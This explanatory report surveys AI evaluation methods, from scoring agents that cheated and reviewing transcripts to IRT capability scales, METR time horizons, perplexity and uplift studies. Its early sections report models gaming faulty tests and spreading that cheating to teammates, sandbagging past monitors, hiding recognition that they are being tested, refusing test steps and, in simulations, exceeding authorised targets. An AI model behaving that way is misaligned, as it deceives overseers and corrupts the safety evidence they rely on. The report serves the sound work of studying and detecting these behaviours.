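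Testers also have to decide how to score the runs in which a model cheated. Suppose a model passes 400 of 1,000 runs, 48 of them by cheating. Its score is 40% if the testers count those 48 runs as passes, 35.2% if they mark them as failures, and 37.0% if they discard them. Marking them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the tasks without cheating. Discarding them may overstate it, if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't do. The best solution is to close the loophole and run those tasks again.

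### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most tests run one agent at a time, but companies increasingly use teams of agents that build on each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads in such teams. Vaid preregistered the 17 experiments, fixing their design and analysis in advance. They involved six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. About 80% of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

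Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In most of the experiments, a program flagged suspected cheating, and language models that weren't told the experimental condition checked the flagged cases.

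When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Even in the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents cheated.

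The table brings together results from several of the experiments.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work from teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, then a new problem with an empty record | 70% |
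| An empty record on both problems | 32% |

The effect on new problems largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw unlabelled work from six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, 30% of agents were cheating three rounds after the first exposure, or 12% if honest agents posted warnings. The results depended heavily on the task, as no agents cheated on the other problem.

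Results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. Vaid concludes that evaluations should let agents see their teammates' graded work. The findings are a good reason to test agents in teams if they will work in teams, but the percentages do not predict how often such teams cheat in practice, because every task contained a fault that invited cheating and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

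### Reviewing transcripts

Testers find most cheating, refusals and broken tools by reading transcripts, but a large evaluation produces too many to read in full. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure that combines human reading with automatic scanning. The team included staff from UK AISI, CAISI and METR. Their example is a set of hacking tests on which models had scored unexpectedly low.

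Testers first decide what they want to find out and collect the complete logs in a database. In one example, the database held 1,247 transcripts from four models. Testers then read a random sample to get a general picture, but they should also pick runs that hit a limit, succeeded suspiciously quickly, or solved a hard task after failing easier ones. In the example, reading the transcripts showed that some agents had refused to carry out key steps or had stopped halfway.

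The next step is to define categories. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals, because models phrased them in different ways. Dubois and colleagues therefore defined four categories:

- **No refusal:** the agent earnestly tries to do the task.
- **Partial refusal:** it objects but makes real progress.
- **Indirect refusal:** it avoids the task without saying so.
- **Critical refusal:** it keeps refusing and never attempts the task.

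They put these definitions into a prompt for a language model, which classified each transcript. Such a classifier is called a scanner. In early trials on 10 to 20 transcripts, the scanner sometimes continued the hacking task instead of classifying the transcript, so they clarified its instructions. The scanner also has to explain each verdict and cite the relevant messages, which makes mistakes easier to spot. CAISI found that its own scanners improved when it gave them the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. CAISI also combines verdicts from several models.

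Testers then validate the scanner by comparing its results with human labels. In the example, the two matched on 99.0% of 400 samples. Dubois and colleagues then widened the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that gave up and called the task unsolvable, and checked the scanner against the same validation set again. A fresh set would have been a stricter check, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends validating on a held-out set.

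High agreement can be misleading when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain cheating, and a scanner finds 18 of them but also flags 20 honest ones. It classifies 97.8% of the transcripts correctly, but a scanner that never flagged anything would classify 98% correctly. It is more informative to report that the scanner finds 90% of the cheating and that 47% of its flags are correct. Testers also need to read many unflagged transcripts. If 20 of 962 unflagged transcripts contained cheating, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 11% of the time.

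Finally, testers use the results to correct the score or repeat the affected runs, for example with a different prompt if the model refused. If they switch scanner models, they have to validate the scanner again, because models respond differently to the same instructions.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is harder to scan for than a refusal, because models don't always put it into words. Researchers measure it in three ways.

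| Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model whether a transcript comes from a test | Whether it can tell tests from real use | The question itself suggests a test, and the answer may be dishonest |
| Count unprompted mentions of a test | How often recognition appears in writing | It misses recognition that the model doesn't write down |
| Examine the model's internal activity | Signs of recognition, written or not | It needs access to the model's internals, and the methods are unreliable |

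In the first large study, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked nine leading models whether each of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from a test or from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The highest score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts.

Li and colleagues, working with UK AISI, updated the method with 746 transcripts. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. These scores cannot be compared directly with those from 2025 because the transcripts and questions both changed.

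Li and colleagues also found two sources of bias. A question that works well for one model can be almost useless for another, so using the same questions for all of them understated some scores by up to 0.08. Every model also judged the real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use. Which model wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings and can change how the models rank.

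Results for recent models vary widely with the method and the test, so a rate means little without a description of the test. Apollo Research, a testing group, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models showed evaluation awareness in their written reasoning less than 5% of the time in every condition.

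A transcript that doesn't mention a test is not evidence that the model failed to recognise it. UK AISI compared two Claude models, and Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, give the results:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |

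Someone who read only the transcripts would have concluded that the newer model was much less aware of tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, similarly reports that 6.5% of turns showed recognition of a test only in the model's internal activity, while about 1% showed it in writing. Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its reasoning text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

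Donnelly and colleagues tested whether current methods can detect this silent recognition. They trained an open-weight Qwen model to add the symbol § to its answer when it recognised a test, but not to mention the test in its reasoning. On questions from the academic benchmark MMLU, the model added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers, while its reasoning referred to a test question in only 17%. They then tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal activity, and none reliably predicted when the symbol would appear. The study used one specially trained model, which reacted mainly to exam-style questions. But such obvious cues should have made recognition easier to detect, which suggests that these methods would also struggle in harder cases.

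### Detecting deliberate underperformance

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set two UK AISI teams against each other. The first team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not underperform, but the first team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the second team. The second team had 160 person-hours to identify the underperforming models without training any of them, and then another 80 in which it could train them.

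The investigators classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models as sandbaggers. They got two right in the second phase. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

| Method | Result | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and trying special prompts | Failed, because the sandbaggers closely imitated a weaker model | Ordinary use |
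| Probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in internal activity | Gave useful evidence, but the odd habits caused false alarms | Model internals |
| Training on examples from a different test | Missed models that underperformed only on selected tests | Permission to train |
| Training on one correct example from the same test | Restored every sandbagger's full performance, but sometimes improved honest models too | Permission to train |

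The last method can't show which models were sandbagging, but it is still useful because a tester checking for dangerous capabilities mainly needs a model's full score, not the reason for the low one. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* explains that identifying sandbaggers still matters because a model that hides its abilities may be deceptive in other ways.

The method is limited because outside testers often don't have permission to train a model, and because it is hard to write a perfect example for an open-ended task. The models in the game may also have been easier to restore than one that underperforms to pursue its own goal. However, a model that has to reason about when to underperform may reveal this in writing. Probes don't yet make up for these limits. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026)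 cites evidence that they vary between models and generalise poorly to other kinds of deception.

The evidence that models can sandbag is much stronger than the evidence that they do so unprompted. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites research in which leading models underperformed undetected 16% to 36% of the time while a monitor checked their reasoning. OpenAI likewise found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. But *White Box Control at UK AISI*, a 2025 update, reports that a UK AISI team found no overt signs of sandbagging in data from its past tests. This is somewhat reassuring about the models of the time, though the search could not have found a model that hid its underperformance well.

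### How far the problems undermine safety conclusions

Some testers have withheld results because of evaluation awareness. Anthropic did not publish full results from three scenarios involving blackmail and other crimes because Claude Haiku 4.5 had clearly recognised the tests, and Anthropic did not trust the model's behaviour to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment for the same reason.

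Others have found smaller effects. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests much more often than earlier models, but that this awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the research as mixed. In one study, adding or removing remarks about a test hardly changed the behaviour of open-weight models. In others, such remarks increased refusals or reduced covert misbehaviour. The studies used different models and tests, so all of these findings may be right. The open-weight study covered only written awareness, so it provides little evidence about models that recognise a test without mentioning it.

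OpenAI designed a test to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Later that month, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests differ, so the results can both be correct, but Astra's 0% in OpenAI's test does not show that it stays within its limits elsewhere. Astra may have recognised the test, or it may simply handle that kind of situation well. A 9 September update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that seeing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

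One response is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI researchers have proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having the new model write a new one. This gives the model a real user's request, but few real conversations contain the situations that worry safety researchers most. Realism also doesn't guarantee that a model will take a situation seriously, as UK AISI's investigation of its July 2026 incident showed.

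Testers can also study real use, where models have less reason to suspect a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites internal signs that models recognised a test in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that Claude users had agreed to share. This makes real use better evidence of ordinary behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence about rare events. A situation that arises once in a million jobs has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 100,000.

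A third approach is to change a model's internal activity during a test so that the model is less likely to recognise the test, and see whether its behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model sometimes became more likely to misbehave, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). This method measures the effect of awareness more directly than counting remarks does, but it requires access that outside testers rarely have. The results from Donnelly and colleagues also suggest that testers can't be sure they have found all of a model's awareness of being tested.

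Evaluation awareness weakens some results more than others. Success without cheating is still evidence of ability, and harmful behaviour is still a warning, even if the model recognised the test. Failure and good behaviour are less conclusive, because a model that fails may be sandbagging and one that behaves well may be doing so because it recognised the test. Yet a developer would cite these results to show that a model is safe. *The Evaluation Differential* therefore proposes an audit that limits each claim to what the test can support. For example, a developer could say that a model attacked no outside systems in 500 simulated runs and mentioned a test in 9% of them, but not that it would never attack one in real use.

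## Putting different models on one scale

Governments and buyers often want a single figure for how capable a model is or how far it trails its rivals. To produce one, testers have to combine results from tests that differ in difficulty and were not all run on every model.

### Why average scores mislead

The simplest method is to average each model's benchmark scores, but averages can mislead when the models were tested on different benchmarks. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) published results for three American models and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 72.1% across nine benchmarks, and OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini averaged 72.8% across eight. GPT-5.4 mini's average leaves out ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of abstract reasoning, because technical problems spoiled its run. DeepSeek scored only 46% on that test. On the eight benchmarks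 with scores for both models, DeepSeek averaged 75.4%, compared with GPT-5.4 mini's 72.8%.

If testers drop every benchmark that some model did not take, they soon have very few left. Models released two years apart may have hardly any useful tests in common, because the older tests are saturated and the older models fail almost everything on the newer ones.

Averages also treat every percentage point as equal. This is a mistake because a smaller gain in points can be a larger gain in the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that improves from 50% to 60% raises its odds from 1 to 1.5. One that improves from 90% to 98% gains fewer points, but its odds rise more than fivefold, from 9 to 49.

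### The one-parameter model

Item response theory (IRT) deals with both problems by estimating the models' abilities and the items' difficulties together. Psychologists developed it for exams, to estimate students' abilities and the difficulties of the questions.

The simplest version assumes that ability multiplies the odds of success and difficulty divides them:

odds of success = e^ability ÷ e^difficulty = e^(ability − difficulty)

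A chance equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, which gives:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

This is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% where ability equals difficulty and flattens out towards 0% and 100%. Statisticians call this the one-parameter model because difficulty is the only parameter for each item. More elaborate versions also let items differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. The mixed models that NIST recommends for margins of error use the same curve.

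When two models attempt the same item, the stronger model's odds of success are e^(difference in ability) times the weaker model's, however hard the item is. Because difficulty cancels out, evaluators can compare models that never took the same test, as long as the tests are linked, for example by shared items.

Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy test and model C scores 30% on a hard one. Model B took both, scoring 80% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. If the items within each test are equally difficult, A's odds of answering an item correctly are 2.25 times B's (9 ÷ 4), and C's are about 1.71 times B's (0.43 ÷ 0.25). A's odds are therefore only about 1.3 times C's, and C would have scored about 87% on the easy test. With dozens of models and thousands of items, a program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

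The scale's zero point is arbitrary, because adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the chances unchanged. Only the gaps between models are meaningful, and scores from different fits are not directly comparable.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI fitted this model to results from 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to each of five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain. The nine benchmarks in its main comparison were these:

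| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| PortBench (rebuilding software tools) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
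| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% | No score |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| **IRT score** | **1260 ± 28** | **999 ± 27** | **800 ± 28** | **749 ± 46** |

Two of the nine benchmarks were not public. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps the ARC-AGI-2 set semi-private, so a few outside organisations may have seen the tasks, and PortBench is CAISI's own. All the agent tests used the same Inspect scaffold, with budgets of 500,000 or one million weighted tokens.

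On CAISI's scale, a 200-point lead triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 460 points, or 2.3 steps of 200, so its odds are 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times as high. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, a success rate of about 93%. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the gap has a margin of error of about 40 points, which puts the ratio of the odds between about 10 and 16. The tripling is rounded, and CAISI's later reports describe the scale as a tenfold increase in the odds for every 400 points. That would make the ratio about 14, but the success rate would still be about 93%.

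Only one benchmark in the table shows a gap that large, and GPT-5.5 got everything right on it. On the hacking puzzles, 71% against 32% is an odds ratio of about 5. Much of the discrepancy can come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, and the weaker model solves 95%, 50% and 1% of them. A model with 12.5 times the odds on every task would solve 99.6%, 93% and 11%. The averages are 49% and 68%, which give an odds ratio of only 2.2. The 12.5 figure therefore applies to a single task of a given difficulty and is a poor guide to the difference between two benchmark scores.

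A single number also hides how uneven DeepSeek's results were. It matched or beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, but was 14 to 17 points behind on hacking, PortBench and abstract reasoning. The one-parameter statistical model assumes that a task that is hard for one AI model is hard for all of them, so it can only average over such differences. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well.

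### What "eight months behind" means

To measure the gap in months, CAISI plotted each model's score against its release date and looked for when American models had reached DeepSeek's level. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also fitted trend lines through each country's leading models, and the Chinese line runs roughly eight months behind the American one.

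The 28-point margin of error on DeepSeek's score has little effect on the estimated lag. Opus 4.6, then about two months old, scored 999. If GPT-5 stood at about 800, American models had gained about 200 points in six months, or 33 a month, so the margin amounts to a little under a month in either direction. The lag measures how long ago American models were at DeepSeek's current level, so it doesn't predict when DeepSeek will reach 1260, which could take more or less than eight months.

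Other indices give shorter lags. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It finds the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open model and counts the days between the two releases, which gives a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with GPT-5.4, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), also based on Artificial Analysis scores, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind.

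The estimates disagree partly because they compare different groups of models. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while the four-month figure comes from comparing open models with closed ones. When Epoch AI compared the two countries, it found an average lag of seven months since 2023, close to CAISI's result, with a range of four to fourteen months.

The choice between public and private tests matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models* compared the two and found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. That alone would turn a four-month gap into one of nearly eight months. Private tests can also exaggerate the gap, because testers often use outside hosting companies that may run open models badly. This is less of a concern with CAISI's figures, because the centre ran DeepSeek on hardware it controlled,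 used the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond.

The indices may also differ less on the size of the capability gap than on how many months it represents. Epoch AI describes the average gap between open and closed models as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI placed DeepSeek level with GPT-5 and measured it against GPT-5.5, so the two organisations found gaps of about the same size but translated them into different numbers of months. A lag in months is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the gap and the models at each end of it.

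### Three criticisms of CAISI's figure

CAISI works for a government that wants American models to win. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Under the president's AI Action Plan, the centre must evaluate leading Chinese models and assess the state of international competition.

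The 2026 report doesn't discuss this interest, but it gives the formula, token budgets and settings, so outsiders can check much of the work. It also includes a finding that favours DeepSeek. V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across the seven. In 2025 the centre had reported that a comparable American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best.

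UK AISI also found a lag. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the 32-step simulated break-in, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. Britain is an American ally, so it is not neutral, but it has much less to gain from a poor result for DeepSeek than the United States does. Its findings are hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's claim to match models two months old.

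A different complaint about the private tests is that nobody outside CAISI can inspect PortBench for faults. CAISI responds that its private tests are the uncontaminated ones, an advantage they share with other private tests, and it has promised to publish a detailed description of PortBench. The result doesn't rest on private tests alone. DeepSeek was also far behind on the hacking puzzles, which CAISI has made public, although CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the puzzles.

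The strongest criticism concerns the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro looks about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own technical report, but about as good as GPT-5 on CAISI's. CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmarks beforehand and did not pick them according to the results. That rules out one kind of bias, but benchmarks fixed in advance can still favour tasks that American models happen to do well.

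The result also depends on how the tests are weighted. A plain average of the nine scores puts GPT-5.5 about 14 points ahead of DeepSeek. Giving the five domains equal weight, as CAISI did in its fit, widens the lead to 20 points because it reduces the influence of three mathematics tests on which the models nearly tie. With equal weights, ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test among the nine, may account for as much as a fifth of the result. Equal weights are reasonable, but so are others, and CAISI could show how much the choice matters by publishing the lag with each domain left out in turn.

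### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

CAISI used the same method to assess Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. CAISI also fitted a separate statistical model to the cyber results. On that scale, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of about four months. UK AISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on its short hacking tasks. On the long break-in, GLM-5.2 did only as well as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

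The scores are weak evidence that China cut the overall lag from eight months to six in a few weeks. GLM-5.2 scored about seven points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on the hacking puzzles, but the two models were within about two points of each other on the other seven benchmarks used to test both. Yet CAISI matched them to American models released four months apart.

The tests had also changed. The July assessment has no abstract reasoning domain, so ARC-AGI-2, one of DeepSeek's weakest tests, no longer counts. Leaving that domain out of the May results would reduce GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek from 20 points to about 17, with no change in either model. Some of the narrowing may be real, but readers can't tell from the two reports how much.

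The July report makes the uncertainty easier to see by drawing a shaded band around each trend line to show which straight lines are consistent with the data. It defines a frontier model as one that scores higher than every earlier model from the same country, and fits the trend only from OpenAI's o1 onwards, when leading models began to reason at length before answering. IRT can estimate ability from a single test, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3, but such an estimate gives little information about skills that the test leaves out.

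Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to NIST. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cyber index at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

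That is longer than the four months CAISI and UK AISI found for GLM-5.2 on short tasks, but it doesn't mean that Z.ai lost ground, because the indices use different tests and the closed frontier moved unevenly in the meantime. UK AISI had measured some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and had warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat them. After a jump like that, an open model can improve quickly and still fall further behind. Lags also differ between skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

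### METR's time horizon

An IRT score doesn't show what a model can do, because a value such as 1,260 points has no meaning outside the statistical fit. METR's time horizon measures models in a familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using 170 software and reasoning tasks that take people from a few seconds to many hours.

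METR pays people with relevant skills to attempt the tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. Where it has no such record, it estimates the time. It then runs an AI agent on each task several times and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve is the same as in item response theory, but METR takes the difficulty of a task from the human time and does not have to infer it from the models' answers:

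chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(slope × log₂(horizon ÷ human time)))

The horizon is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time, because the logarithm is zero when the human time equals the horizon. The slope shows how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. Each doubling of task length divides its odds of success by about 1.8. On an eight-hour task, two doublings beyond the horizon, it would succeed about 23% of the time. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 24 minutes. The 80% figure is more relevant to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

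The horizon measures how difficult a task a model can complete, not how long the model takes. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only ten minutes for a task that takes a person two hours, and it may fail at many two-hour jobs that are unlike the ones METR tested. Most of METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas an employee's work often depends on things only colleagues know.

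In the 2025 study, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, but METR described it as extremely noisy. The 95% interval ran from 6 to 98 hours, a range of four doublings, or more than two years of progress at the earlier rate.

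The problem is that there are too few long tasks. METR had enlarged its set to 228 tasks a month earlier, but only 31 take people more than eight hours. Once a model passes most of the long tasks, the set can't show where its success rate drops to 50%, so the estimate depends on extending the fitted curve beyond the data. A few more successes or failures can then move the time horizon by many hours. Cheating makes this worse, as it did in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, because even a few false successes on long tasks can raise the estimate substantially.

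New tasks would help, but they are slow and expensive to make. To time a task that takes a month, METR would have to pay several experts for a month each, and some of them would fail. Time horizon estimates can also depend on the token budget. UK AISI's estimates for cyber tasks rose steeply when it allowed more tokens. For the strongest models, treating a time horizon as a rough lower bound is safer than comparing two horizons hour by hour.

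### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

All these measures depend on someone writing tasks that the best models can't yet do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using perplexity, which doesn't require such tasks. Language models first learn by predicting the next token in a vast amount of text, and perplexity measures how well they do this on text they haven't seen. Pachocki considers this initial training the main source of a model's intelligence, which later training and tools only harness. He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and to use it as a basis for shared safety standards.

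To calculate perplexity, a tester records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averages the natural logarithms of these probabilities and reverses the sign. The result is the log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. If a model gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two successive tokens, the log-perplexity is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens.

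OpenAI published its own figures, measured on a collection of its internal source code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2.7. The company hesitated to release the numbers because competitors can use them to tell how advanced its models are.

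On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested perplexity as the measure. The limits would move over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Perplexity has advantages for this purpose because it changes smoothly, needs no grader, and can be measured during training, when a developer can still stop. It also reflects improvements in method that a limit on computing power would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one such metric and quotes a METR employee who doubts that it is exactly the right one but prefers it to computing power alone.

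Comparing different companies' models by perplexity would require testing them on the same text, because perplexity depends on the text, and other developers can't run their models on OpenAI's private code. The companies would need a common set of documents that none of them had trained on, which raises the same problems of secrecy and leaks as any other private test. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so testers would have to convert the results to a common unit, such as loss per character.

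Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it as a measure would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

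That last objection is the most serious for a limit on capability. Perplexity describes the model just after it has learned to predict text. A developer that had reached the limit could spend its money on reinforcement learning, better scaffolds or larger token budgets, all of which can make the finished system more capable without changing its perplexity score. Perplexity could still serve as an early warning during training, but any agreed limit would also have to cover what the finished system can do in tests.

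## Testing with people: help given to users and strength of safeguards

The tests described so far measure what a model does on its own. Governments that worry about misuse also need to know how much the model helps its users and how hard it is to get past its safeguards.

### What a test of the model alone leaves out

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But experts wrote those questions in technical language. A beginner in a laboratory may not recognise a wrong answer and still has to do the work by hand.

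An uplift study compares how well people perform a task with and without the model. If 30% of people with the model complete the task and 25% of people without it do, the uplift is 5 percentage points, regardless of the model's benchmark scores.

A model can give expert-level advice without helping users much. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Amazon had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased model and others used only the internet. Expert reviewers judged the model's instruction to be at expert level or better in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the field. The highest figure was for chemistry, yet the model gave no material uplift there. Only the radiological plans improved enough to meet the study's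 criteria.

### Setting up an uplift study

Official American guidance on these studies is still a draft. NIST opened the draft, SP 2400-801, for comment on 24 November (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

Testers can also draw on two other publications about randomised controlled trials (RCTs). In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of running uplift studies and sorted their difficulties into nine challenges. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) adapted standards from medicine, economics and other fields into 33 guidelines.

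In a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, for example, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether language models helped novices with hands-on biology (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

The first step is to recruit participants who resemble the people the decision is about. The trial had 153 participants from the Boston area, with at most two weeks' experience of the main techniques. Half had a background in biological sciences, so they were probably more comfortable in a laboratory than most people. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before the trial, which reduced the differences in their skill with AI.

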